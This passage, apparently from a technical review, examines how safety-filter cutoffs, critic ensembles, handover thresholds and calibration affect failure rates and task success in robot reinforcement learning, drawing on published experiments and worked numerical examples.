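The same grid also shows how caution can stop the task altogether. The system trains several networks and can combine their estimates in three ways:

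- The optimistic rule refuses an action only if every network's estimate is below the minimum.
- The realist rule refuses it if the average is below the minimum.
- The pessimistic rule refuses it if any single estimate is below the minimum.

Suppose five networks estimate the probability of recovery at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The pessimistic rule rejects the action if the required minimum is above 0.3, the realist rule if it is above 0.6, and the optimistic rule if it is above 0.9. A minimum of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the engineer also states the rule.

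On the grid, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently. With the other two, the robot failed to solve the task at larger minimums, probably because it can learn that a square is safe only by going there and coming back. A strict filter blocks the visit while the estimate is low, so the estimate stays low. On the tasks with continuous movement, the choice of rule made little difference, perhaps because a network can apply what it learned in one position to nearby ones.

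How a designer trains the task policy can matter as much as the cutoff. Thananjeyan and colleagues record each refused action as if the robot had taken it, along with what happened after the recovery policy stepped in. The task policy then learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a recovery instead of the goal. When they recorded the recovery policy's action instead, the robot rarely completed its task. An engineer who saw only this result might have mistakenly concluded that the cutoff was too strict.

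### More time instead of more distance

A robot can also trade time for safety without keeping further from danger. *Leave no Trace* lets the reset policy make several attempts before a person steps in to do a hard reset. On the puck task, one attempt gave 64% fewer hard resets than standard training. Four attempts gave about 86% fewer, while the reward fell by less than 25%. On the cliff task, extra attempts brought hard resets close to zero without changing the reward.

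The drawback is that the robot spends time trying to recover from situations where recovery is impossible, and it learns nothing during that time. More attempts also help only with mistakes the robot can undo, such as pushing a puck into a corner, and not with ones like falling into lava. Part of the improvement comes from the definition of irreversibility, because the system counts a state as irreversible only after all its attempts have failed.

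The cutoff can be measured in time. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) measure risk as the number of steps a safety policy would need to return to a region known to be safe. They first train the safety policy on its own, with a reward of 1 for every step inside the safe region, so its expected discounted reward shows how long the return will take. With a discount of 0.99, for example, a return in 30 steps is worth about 74 and a return in 70 steps about 49.5. The system predicts a range of possible return times and averages the slowest 10%.

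The true return time from a doomed state is infinite, but a neural network gives smooth outputs and may predict a finite time. The researchers therefore added a distance test. If the safety policy's predicted path comes too close to a failure state, the system sets the return time to 500 steps, the length of a full run, and the safety policy takes over.

### Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back

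Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set two thresholds on the return time. The safety policy takes over when the time rises above the first, and the goal policy resumes when it drops below the second, lower one. They say they use this gap because they trust the goal policy less than the safety policy. A thermostat can have a similar gap between two temperatures, but for a different reason, which is to keep the heating from switching on and off every few seconds.

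The experiments tested different sets of thresholds on a cart that must move to target positions while balancing a pole, and on a simulated drone that must fly to target points. Each set had 12 training runs on the cart and 9 on the drone.

| Task | Take over above | Hand back below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 30 steps | 30 steps | No mistakes in any run, but the cart reached few goals |
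| Cart | 70 steps | 70 steps | Very poor safety, and the cart reached more goals |
| Cart | 70 steps | 30 steps | Best compromise |
| Drone | 10 or 20 steps | The same number | Best safety |
| Drone | 20 steps | 10 steps | Much less stable |

The second and third rows have the same threshold for taking over, so the improvement must come from the other threshold, which keeps the safety policy in control until the cart is well away from danger. On the drone, the same kind of change made the results worse, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues do not explain why. Two tasks with opposite results do not support a general preference for a gap between the two thresholds.

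In the worst run with thresholds of 70 and 30, the cart made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so this is at most 2.7% of episodes. The drone's safest version made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps, or at most 0.35% of episodes. Some runs on each task had no mistakes.

Much of this variation came from the safety policy, not from chance during the later training. The 12 cart runs used 4 separately trained safety policies, with 3 runs each. One policy led to no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst led to more than 25. The experiment is therefore closer to a sample of 4 than of 12 for judging a pair of thresholds. Every mistake on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control, after a handover that came too late.

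The filter also put some goals out of reach. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method without safety measures. The researchers attribute this to some goals being close to the ends of the track, and the distances support their explanation. The track ends 2.4 metres from the centre, and the distance test reacts to any predicted path that goes beyond 2.16 metres. The outermost goals are exactly at that limit. The drone's goals are all at least 10 centimetres inside the equivalent boundary, and the drone covered them almost as well as it did with the standard method.

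### A danger zone that was too wide

A designer can also ask for more caution by widening the zone that counts as dangerous. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) defines this zone by a physical measurement instead of a learned probability. In three navigation tasks, the zone is a circle around each trap. In a task where a robot hand turns an egg, a force of more than 20 newtons crushes the egg, so with a margin of 1 newton the zone begins at 19 newtons.

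Their system stores actions that previously took the robot out of the zone. When the robot is in danger again, the system looks up actions from similar situations. If the policy's choice is among them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it takes the stored action that earned the highest reward.

Hsu and colleagues varied the width of the zone on six tasks and tested the trained robots. On most tasks a wider zone led to fewer failures. The exception was Fetch Push, in which an arm pushes an upright block to a target and fails if the block topples. Hsu and colleagues explain that a large zone cannot precisely capture the moment when the block begins to tip.

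The system may add to the problem by storing an action only if that single action took the robot from inside the zone to outside it. With a wide zone, such actions come from the outer edge, where the block is barely tilted. The store then contains few actions that would help when the block is about to fall, and the robot may repeat a gentle correction when it needs a strong one. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that one-step recoveries may not be enough in complex situations.

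Other settings also changed the failure rate. The system groups similar situations into clusters, and the number of clusters is unrelated to how cautious the robot should be. Yet on a task where the hand turns a pen, the failure rate varied from 21% to 37% depending on that number. An engineer who changes the width of the zone and sees the failure rate change by a few percentage points should first check how much it varies when the zone stays the same.

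### Removing dangerous connections from a map

Some planners apply a cutoff before the robot sets off. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) build a map from situations the robot met in training. For each connection between two points on the map, learned value functions estimate the number of steps and the exposure to danger. The planner deletes connections whose estimated danger is above a cutoff and finds a route through the rest. It can also plan collision-free routes for several robots at once.

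The table compares the average cost that the robots accumulated on a map with an obstacle in the centre, using this planner and an earlier one that ignores cost.

| Difficulty | Robots | No connections deleted | Costly connections deleted | Success rate of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1.38 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Easy | 20 | 10.51 | 2.72 | 100% |
| Medium | 1 | 2.30 | 1.59 | 100% |
| Medium | 20 | 8.73 | 4.78 | 98% |
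| Hard | 1 | 4.05 | 3.09 | 100% |
| Hard | 20 | 11.96 | 8.36 | 100% |

Deleting connections did not lower the success rate in any of these cases, but the benefit is smaller than it looks in the table. A single robot that headed straight for its goal without a map had a cost of 0.46 on easy problems and 1.58 on medium ones, about the same as with the safer map. On those problems, the deletions only removed the extra cost that planning on a map had added.

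The hard problems give better evidence. The robot's cost was 3.98 without a map and 3.09 with the safer map. The safer planner also uses a policy with extra training to avoid cost, but the map probably accounts for most of the difference, because that policy on its own had a cost of 4.19. Costs varied widely between problems, with a standard deviation of about 4.

These figures compare one cutoff with no cutoff, so they don't show how results change across a range of cutoffs. The way the map is built suggests that results would change in jumps, as with the gap between two pits, because the route changes only when the planner deletes a connection that the route uses.

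The cutoff also applies to each connection, not the whole route, so small costs can add up, as small risks do in a filter that tests each action separately.

### Reporting failures together with goals

Any experiment that counts only failures will favour cutoffs that stop the robot from working, because a robot that never moves will not fall into a pit. Feng and colleagues warn that if the cost limit in training is too low, the policy concentrates on reducing cost and neglects its goals.

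Hsu and colleagues saw this problem in a comparison method called intrinsic fear, which treats all states within a set number of steps of a failure as dangerous. On a navigation task, it had the fewest failures during training, 14% as many as the worst method, but also the lowest reward. Srinivasan and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem with a simulated hand that rotates a cube. Their filtered policy dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an unfiltered policy was better at the task, and they concluded that the filter can be overly cautious.

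Combining the counts of successes and violations into one number does not solve the problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned their cutoffs to maximize the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The table shows this ratio for three invented robots, each with 1,000 runs.

| Result | Lenient cutoff | Strict cutoff | Robot that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
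| Failures | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Goals reached | 900 | 200 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 790 | 1,000 |
| Ratio | 17.7 | 18.3 | 1 |

The strict cutoff has the best ratio of successes to failures, although the robot reaches its goal in only a fifth of its runs. Counting failures alone would make it look five times safer than the lenient cutoff, but nearly all of that difference comes from the robot completing fewer deliveries. To make 900 deliveries, a warehouse would have to send the robot out 4,500 times under the strict cutoff, and it would have 45 failures instead of 50.

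The robot that never moves scores higher than a robot with 50 successes and 100 failures, whose ratio is about 0.5. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot successes and violations separately. Those plots show that their system succeeded less often than the best alternative on the block-lifting task with a moving arm.

Averages can also hide the harm done by a strict cutoff when they leave out failed runs. For its tasks with continuous movement, *Leave no Trace* gives medians over only the seeds that solved the task. In most of its experiments every seed did, so leaving out failures made no difference. But if a strict minimum had prevented three seeds out of five from learning, the median would have described only the other two. Average path length has the same weakness when an experiment measures it only on successful runs. A strict cutoff may leave only the short, easy trips, so the average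 path can get shorter while the robot becomes less useful.

A fair comparison would use the same starting points and goals for every cutoff. It would give the share of runs that ended in failure, reached the goal, or did neither. It would compare path lengths only for trips that the robot completed at every cutoff.

### Smooth, sudden and reversed responses

How gradually behaviour changes with the cutoff depends partly on what an experiment averages over. Srinivasan and colleagues used one start and one goal, so the robot took either the bridge or the detour. For the cart, each goal near the end of the track is either within reach or not, but the success rate over all goals can change gradually as the margin grows. A delivery robot that drives the same route every day will probably change its behaviour suddenly as the cutoff varies, even if the published curve for its method is smooth.

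Learning can also produce sudden changes. The robot on the small grid stopped solving its task once the minimum was too high for it to explore. For Pan and colleagues' hopping robot, costs stayed moderate over a wide range of settings and then rose sharply. A team that tests two cutoffs on the flat part of such a curve will conclude that the setting hardly matters.

Reversals are rarer in these experiments, and in the two clear ones the stricter setting changed what the robot did in danger as well as how early it reacted. On Fetch Push, the wider zone changed which recovery actions the robot could use. On the drone, the lower threshold for handing back control kept the safety policy active for longer. A stricter cutoff guarantees only that the filter refuses more actions, so whether failures become rarer depends on what the robot does instead.

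Most of these experiments count failures while the robot is still learning. That measure suits a team that trains on a real machine, but not one that installs a finished policy and leaves it unchanged. The cutoff also affects what the robot learns. In the first phase of training, Srinivasan and colleagues choose actions with hazard values just below the cutoff to teach the critic where the boundary lies. Different cutoffs therefore produce different critics, so changing the cutoff after training may not reproduce the published effect.

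The failure rates in these simulations are also far above what most people would accept from a real machine. With the standard settings of Hsu and colleagues, trained robots failed at rates from 10% on Fetch Push to 45% on one navigation task. A change that halves such a rate may not prevent the failures of a robot that fails once in a thousand runs, because those rare failures can have different causes.

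The clearance that a cutoff requires also depends heavily on the simulator's level of noise, as in the cliff calculation. If a real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a critic trained in the simulator will give hazard values that are too low, and the robot will walk too close to the edge at the same cutoff. Srinivasan and colleagues tune the cutoff and the discount on an easier task because they consider it unsafe to tune them on the harder one, so the robot starts the harder task before anyone has measured the cutoff's failure rate there.

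## Tests of learned hazard values against measured failure rates

If a critic gives a state a hazard value of 0.01, the robot should fail in 1% of runs from that state. In a simulator, researchers can check this by returning the robot to the same state thousands of times and counting its failures.

### Four thousand runs from every state

Fontanari and colleagues compared learned hazard values with measured failure rates for their hopping robot and for a simulated race between two drones. Their critic estimates the probability of reaching the goal without failing. They assume that every run eventually either reaches the goal or fails, so a success probability of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard value of 0.01. For each system, they ran the same policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states.

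Even 4,000 runs leave some doubt about a failure rate close to 1%. The researchers therefore calculated a 99.5% Wilson interval for each state. This is a range of success rates compatible with the count, and it stays reliable for rates near 0 or 1. A state counted as safe if its whole interval was at or above 0.99, unsafe if the whole interval was below 0.99, and unclear otherwise. By the usual two-sided formula, a state with 22 or fewer failures counts as safe and one with 58 or more counts as unsafe. Fewer than 4.5% of the states were unclear.

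The comparison method learns a worst-case value, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and has a natural cutoff of zero. In the drone race, one drone must overtake another whose acceleration it cannot predict exactly. With both methods at their natural cutoffs, the probabilistic critic had far fewer missed alarms and somewhat fewer false ones. The worst-case method missed fewer alarms than the critic only with its cutoff raised above 0.1, where its false alarms exceeded 6%. On the hopping robot, the worst-case method's median rate of missed alarms was about 4 percentage points higher than that of the probabilistic critic, which gave almost no false alarms. Each comparison covers only three training seeds, and on the hopping robot the best seeds of the two methods had nearly the same rate of missed alarms.

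The check took 4 million runs per system. At ten seconds per run, a physical robot would need about 15 months.

It also scores the critic only on which side of 0.99 it puts each state. A critic that outputs 0.991 for every safe state and 0.5 for every unsafe one would get a perfect score, even if neither number matched the real success rate. To check whether an output of 0.01 means a 1% chance of failure, a tester has to group the states with outputs near 0.01 and count how often runs from them fail. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for simulated cars and a balancing pole, using networks that predict from camera images whether the system will stay safe. When the uncorrected networks put the chance of safety above 0.5, their estimates were typically too high.

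A critic can match the average failure rate of a group of states and still be badly wrong about individual states. If 90 states never lead to failure and 10 lead to it in 10% of runs, the average failure rate is 1%, so a critic that outputs 0.01 for all 100 states looks correct. A robot whose task repeatedly takes it through the 10 dangerous states will fail ten times as often as the critic predicts.

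Outputs from different critics may not be comparable even on the same task. In a rice-pouring experiment, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) compares a model that has only camera images with one that combines several kinds of sensor. The camera model gave low failure probabilities to many pours that ended in a spill. A target missed-alarm rate of 12% required a cutoff of 0.02 for the camera model and 0.24 for the multi-sensor model.

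### A critic that called every state unsafe

The failures-only version of Fontanari and colleagues' critic classed every state of the hopping robot as unsafe, so it had no missed alarms but was wrong about every safe state. Of the tested states, 74.6% were unsafe, 23.6% were safe, and the rest were unclear.

Because the training never marked an ending as safe, a success estimate of 0 everywhere matched every target exactly, so more training would not have corrected it. This critic would have scored perfectly on a test that reported only missed alarms.

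A safety discount would remove this solution, but the output would no longer be a probability. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by separating the effect of the state from the effect of the run's length. Over an unlimited run, the probability of staying safe is typically zero from every state, because a robot exposed to any steady risk eventually fails. For large t, the probability of staying safe for t steps is approximately proportional to φ(s) × g^t. The factor g describes how fast the policy's chance of survival shrinks and is the same for every state, while φ(s) measures how safe each state is compared with the others. If one state has twice the φ of another, the robot is about twice as likely to survive a long run from it. With g = 0.999, the chance of survival falls by about 63% over every 1,000 steps. A cutoff on φ sets a minimum only for relative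 safety, so an engineer would still need g, the length of the run and the constant of proportionality to calculate a failure rate.

### A shield set to 99%

Fontanari and colleagues also used their full critic as a filter. A fast task policy, trained without disturbances, had to move the hopping robot 6 metres forward. A slower fallback policy, trained with disturbances, took over when its estimated probability of success after the next step fell below 0.99. The filter averaged this estimate over 100 simulated next states. Every run began in a state with an estimate above 0.99. The table gives the average success rate over 11 seeds, with 100 runs per seed.

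| Largest disturbance | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.15 m/s | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.20 m/s | 91.0% | 83.1% |

The filter prevented about 70% of failures at the two lower noise levels and just under half at the highest. The robot completed the required 99% of runs without failure only at the lowest level. The middle row is the fairest test because the critic's training data had disturbances of up to 0.15 m/s. In that row, the robot failed in 2.8% of runs, above the 1% allowed.

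The researchers attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the task policy visits. The critic learned from runs of the fallback policy, which puts less weight on speed. The task policy may bring the robot into fast, unbalanced positions that rarely occur in those runs, so the critic has little data for estimating their hazard.

Accumulated risk may also contribute, because the critic's values only describe risk under the fallback policy. If the task policy resumes control after each intervention, three handovers that each carry a 1% risk would produce a failure rate of about 3%. In the bottom row, the disturbances are larger than any the critic was trained on, so even a critic that was exact for its training conditions would underestimate the failure rate.

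The middle row is weaker evidence of a shortfall than one would expect from 1,100 runs. At a success rate of 97.2%, chance alone would give groups of 100 runs a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 4.2 points, so chance alone doesn't explain the differences between seeds. Treating the 11 seeds as the sample gives the average a standard error of 1.3 points, so 97.2% is only about 1.4 standard errors below 99%. At the highest noise level, the gap is more than three standard errors.

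### Training data from a more reckless policy

A critic can also overestimate risk if it is trained on a policy that handles danger worse than the deployed one. Suppose the critic is trained on a robot that steps the right way on the slippery ground near the cliff with probability 0.55, while the deployed robot does so with probability 0.6. At 8 cells from the edge, the critic's hazard value is 0.20, but the deployed robot's true risk is 3.9%. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps the deployed robot 15 cells away, where its true risk is 0.2%. If the two robots swap roles, the critic dangerously underestimates the risk. Its hazard value at 8 cells is 0.039, but the clumsier robot falls in 20% of runs from there.

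In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that Recovery RL is too pessimistic about hazards. During offline training, its critic evaluates a task policy that has not yet learned anything, so many harmless states look hazardous. The filter then keeps the robot out of those states, and the robot never collects the data that would correct the critic. They compare this to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never practises on them.

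Zhang, Zhang and colleagues train the critic on the best recovery policy they can learn. A dead end is a state from which every policy fails. In a deterministic world, the exact hazard value of the best recovery policy is 0 in every safe state that isn't a dead end. If every dead end leads to failure within H steps, an action that enters one has a discounted hazard value of at least γ^H, where γ is the safety discount. A cutoff of γ^H therefore blocks every such action and leaves all safe ones available. With a discount of 0.9 and H = 10, that cutoff is about 0.35, and any smaller positive cutoff works equally well. In a random world, hazard values can also fall between 0 and γ^H, so the choice of cutoff matters again. In practice, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a small cutoff to allow for randomness and for the network's errors.

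Both kinds of critic were tested on five simulated navigation tasks, each as a filter added to a policy that had been trained without one. In DynamicEnv, a task with a Point robot, the unfiltered policy violated the safety limits in 52% of runs and earned a reward of 17.4. The task-policy critic cut violations to 0.4% of runs, but it took over in 67% of steps and the reward fell to 1.9. The recovery critic took over in 24% of steps, with violations in 3.2% of runs and a reward of 18.8. In PointGoal1, which has more hazards, the recovery critic was better on every measure. It had no violations in 500 runs, compared with 11.6% for the task-policy critic, and earned twice the reward. Each method had its own cutoff, chosen to give similar safety during training, so these results compare whole systems rather than critics at the same cutoff.

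Data selection can also distort a critic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues keep only the last 100 transitions before each violation, to focus on the data that matter for safety. This is harmless if the same action always has the same result, but it could raise the hazard values if results are random. Suppose a log from the three-plank bridge contains only the runs in which the robot fell. Every recorded step onto the third plank then ended in a fall, and a critic trained on the log would learn a hazard value of 1 for a step whose true value is 0.1.

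### Runs that failure cuts short

A run that ends in failure is shorter than one that doesn't, and a learning method can lose the information in that difference. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found this error in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a robot to reach goals without a designed reward. For each recorded action, the method picks a later state from the same run as an example of a goal that the action leads to. It picks the state h steps later with weight (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), so near states count more than distant ones. The error arises as follows:

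1. Suppose the run contains L more states before it fails. Their weights add up to (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1)) = 1 − γ^L. This sum is the run's survival mass.
2. The standard method divides the weights by this sum so that they total 1. A run that fails after 20 steps then counts as much as one that continues for 500.
3. Averaged over runs, the survival mass Z of an action is the probability that the robot is still going at a future step drawn at random with the original weights.
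4. The true value of an action for reaching a goal is Z multiplied by the goal's share of the surviving future. The standard method leaves out Z.

With γ = 0.99, a run that fails after 20 steps has a survival mass of 0.18, and one that fails after 500 has a mass of 0.99. Dividing by these masses scales the short run up 5.5 times and hardly changes the long one. The robot therefore learns to favour actions that reach the goal but lead to a crash soon afterwards.

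The survival mass Z falls short of 1 by the average of γ^L, which equals the discounted hazard value divided by γ. Li and colleagues' correction therefore amounts to learning a discounted safety critic and adding its output to the goal score.

Their system, Safe-CRL, multiplies each run's contribution to the critic's training by the run's survival mass and adds log Z to the score that the policy maximizes. A small extra network estimates Z. For each recorded action, it learns to predict whether the robot was still running at a randomly drawn future step. The table compares Safe-CRL with the uncorrected method on all 12 tasks, averaged over five seeds, with runs of at most 1,000 steps. Each cell lists the uncorrected method's result first.

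| Task | Steps survived | Steps at the goal | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 555 → 632 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 82% → 83% |
| Car Goal | 465 → 550 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant Goal | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant H-Maze | 587 → 796 | 391 → 413 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 426 → 785 | 216 → 314 | 56% → 46% |
| Ant Big Maze | 300 → 768 | 122 → 371 | 62% → 52% |
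| Ant Big Pitfall | 295 → 821 | 117 → 452 | 73% → 63% |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 491 → 847 | 109 → 348 | 42% → 51% |
| Humanoid Goal | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 130 → 374 | 0.6 → 200 | 6% → 32% |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 121 → 638 | 14 → 493 | 54% → 68% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

Survival improved on every task, but the four-legged Ant reached the goal in fewer runs on five of its six tasks, with drops of 4 to 11 percentage points. The uncorrected Ant often rushed to the goal and then crashed, which still counts as reaching it. The humanoids usually fell before reaching the goal, so more caution helped them reach it more often. Li and colleagues had made the tasks harder than usual, with slippery ground and weaker humanoid joints, and the gains may be smaller on robots that seldom fall.

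Nearly all of the improvement came from the log Z term. In a smaller experiment on Humanoid Goal, adding that term alone raised survival from 114 steps to 397, reweighting the critic alone raised it to 146, and doing both raised it to 413. Multiplying log Z by 5 instead of 1 generally lengthened survival further but had mixed effects on reaching the goal, so this multiplier could be used to adjust how cautious the policy is, much as a cutoff is. Li and colleagues keep it at 1 because their derivation gives that value.

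Li and colleagues show that the policy behaves more safely, but they do not test whether Z is accurate. They show only that predicted survival mass and measured survival time rose together during training on the humanoid tasks. One known error makes Z too high. When the random future step lies beyond the 1,000-step limit, the researchers count the robot as having survived. If the recorded actions are spread evenly over a run that lasts to the limit, this affects about 10% of the run's labels.

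### Errors that travel back from the boundary

Most safety critics learn by bootstrapping, which means they update each state's hazard value using their own estimate for the next state. Information about a failure therefore moves back one step per update. If a critic starts with hazard values of zero and updates every state once per round, a state 50 steps before a certain fall still has a value of zero after 49 rounds. Errors in a state's value spread back to earlier states in the same way.

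*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a humanoid robot. Its critic predicts the worst value of a danger signal over the rest of the run, so it estimates peak harm rather than a probability. The standard target combines the present danger with the critic's estimate for the next step. The paper's alternative takes the largest danger signal over a random number of recorded steps, n. With probability δ^n, where δ is slightly below 1, it also includes the critic's estimate for the state after those steps. The setting λ determines the average n, which is 1/(1 − λ) if the recordings are long enough. This gives 2 steps at λ = 0.5 and 100 at λ = 0.99.

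The table gives the rate of missed alarms, which is the share of states the critic classed as safe among those that led to a violation. The last row is for a critic trained directly on the outcomes of complete runs.

| Training target | Flat ground, simulated | Rough ground, simulated | Thrown balls, simulated | Flat ground, real | Thrown balls, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |
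| λ = 0.5 | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Complete runs | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% |

In simulation, the one-step critic missed about half or more of the dangerous states. With thrown balls, its mean squared error was 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the critic with λ = 0.99, but it missed ten times as many dangerous states. Average error is a poor guide for choosing a critic because a small error can change whether a state is classified as dangerous when its hazard value is close to the cutoff, but matters little otherwise.

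All critics were trained for 2,000 steps, which probably hurt the one-step method most because it needs many updates to pass information about a failure back to earlier states. Chen and colleagues do not report false alarms alongside these figures. The failures-only critic shows why that omission matters, but the λ = 0.99 critic probably did not class everything as unsafe, because its value errors were low.

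The critics were trained in simulation. On the real robot, even the critic trained on complete runs missed about a fifth of the dangerous states. Looking far ahead no longer helped on flat ground, where λ = 0.5 did slightly better than λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy joint readings make the robot's distant future hard to predict, whereas the balls follow smooth paths that motion capture tracks.

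When Li and colleagues trained their survival estimate with bootstrapping instead of observed outcomes, results became much worse on Car Goal and Humanoid Goal but stayed competitive on the Ant tasks they tried. That version also used the lower of two survival estimates, so the added pessimism may account for part of the drop.

### How a filter selects the critic's mistakes

An unbiased critic can still let through too much danger, because the filter selects actions with low critic outputs. Suppose the task policy proposes 20 actions, each with a true hazard of 0.10, and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.04. At a cutoff of 0.05, an action passes if its error is more than 1.25 standard deviations below the mean (below −0.05), which happens with probability 10.6%. The probability that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.894²⁰, or 89%.

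The filter should have refused all 20 actions. If it takes the action with the lowest output, that output is about 0.025 on average, a quarter of the true hazard. Statisticians call this underestimation the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize the most.

The problem remains even if the batch includes a safe action. If one of the 20 actions has a true hazard of 0.02, it passes with a probability of 77%, and on average two of the other 19 also pass, so about 72% of the actions that pass are dangerous. A filter that picks the best of these for the task may well pick a dangerous one, since shortcuts often earn more reward.

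Independent errors are the worst case here. A network gives similar outputs for similar actions, so their errors tend to be correlated. If half of the error variance is common to all 20 actions, the probability that at least one passes drops from 89% to about 53%. If the errors are identical, the probability is 10.6%, the same as for a single action.

Lowering the cutoff is not enough in this example, because keeping the probability of a false pass at 5% with 20 independent errors would require a cutoff of −0.012, and the filter would then refuse most safe actions too. Proposing fewer actions helps, as does measuring failure rates with the number of candidates the robot will use. A critic may look accurate when tested on single actions but still fail when the filter can choose among 100.

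Jang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a real robot arm that had to pour almonds into a pan without spilling any. The policy proposed 50 actions at each step, and the robot took the one with the k-th highest safety score. Higher-ranked actions generally gave better results, but the top-ranked one broke the trend and the tenth did best. Jang and colleagues explain that the highest scores often belong to actions unlike any in the training data. Selection error would produce the same pattern even for familiar actions, and the experiment, with 20 trials per setting, cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

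### Averaging critics and taking the worst

The usual remedy is to train several critics. The filter can then compare either the average or the highest of their outputs with the cutoff. The table continues the example with 20 dangerous actions and a cutoff of 0.05, and assumes the critics' errors are independent. The last column gives the effective cutoff, which is the true hazard at which an action passes half the time.

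| Rule | At least one of 20 dangerous actions passes | A safe action with hazard 0.02 passes | Effective cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 89% | 77% | 0.050 |
| Average of five | 5% | 95% | 0.050 |
| Higher of two | 20% | 60% | 0.028 |
| Highest of five | 0.03% | 28% | 0.005 |

Averaging the critics' outputs reduces the errors without moving the effective cutoff. Taking the highest output makes the filter stricter than its stated cutoff, and the difference grows with the number of critics and the size of their errors. If a team replaces one critic with the highest output of five critics and leaves the cutoff at 0.05, the filter becomes about ten times as strict. The robot may then take long detours or stand still, as robots did under the pessimistic rule in *Leave no Trace*.

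Real critics share more of their errors than the critics in this table, because they usually learn from the same data. If half of the error variance is common to all five critics, averaging them still leaves a 67% chance that a dangerous action passes. Adding more critics will not reveal a danger that is missing from all their data.

Pessimism also varies between states. Critics' estimates tend to be close where data is plentiful and to diverge elsewhere, so the highest estimate rises most in unfamiliar states. This is useful protection, but it means one cutoff corresponds to different failure rates in different states. *SEVI* (2026) uses one cutoff for the higher of two critics' risk estimates and another for the critics' uncertainty.

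Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat high uncertainty as a form of failure. They train seven models to predict the robot's next state and use them to simulate practice runs. A run ends when the robot fails or when the models' uncertainty exceeds a limit, so the learned value covers the risk of either failing or entering unfamiliar states. As the robot collects data, more states become familiar and the filter refuses fewer actions, although the real dangers have not changed.

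The filter's value, Q, also gives a lower bound on the average number of steps before failure. The filter earns 1 point for every step that is safe and familiar, and loses 1/(1 − γ) points when the run ends. If the run ends after T steps, the discounted total is (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ). Q is the average of this total, so the average of γ^T, which is a discounted hazard value, is (1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2. Because the total grows ever more slowly with T, the average T must be at least the base-γ logarithm of that hazard value. With γ = 0.99, Q lies between −100 and 100, and a Q of 80 guarantees an average of at least 229 steps before failure.

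An average time can be long even when some runs fail early. Suppose the robot fails immediately in 10% of runs and never fails in the rest. Q is then exactly 80, and the bound of 229 steps is still correct. The bound also assumes that Q is exact. If the network outputs 90 instead of 80, the bound rises from 229 steps to 298.

In simulation, the method failed at most once per training run on a task where a cart balances a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track. On both tasks tested, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods. Its estimate of the familiar region was cautious, since every state and action that the researchers checked inside the region had a small prediction error, and the models were also accurate well outside it. The method needed data collected in advance without any safety constraint (30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for a walking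 robot), and the failure counts exclude any failures during that collection.

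## Setting the cutoff from calibration data

A calibration set is a collection of runs kept out of training and used only to set the cutoff. It can turn a risk tolerance into a cutoff even when the critic's hazard values are much too high or too low, because the calculation counts real outcomes and uses the hazard values only to rank actions.

### Counting failures at a fixed cutoff

The most direct check is to fix a cutoff, run the filtered policy and count its failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 299 independent runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A team that sees no failures in 299 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If one run fails, the team needs 473 runs in total for the same confidence.

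| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers apply only to a cutoff the team chose before testing. Suppose the team tries ten cutoffs, gives each its own 299 runs and keeps one that had no failures. Even if all ten have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, the team would need to give each cutoff 528 runs and keep one that had no failures.

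### Conformal risk control step by step

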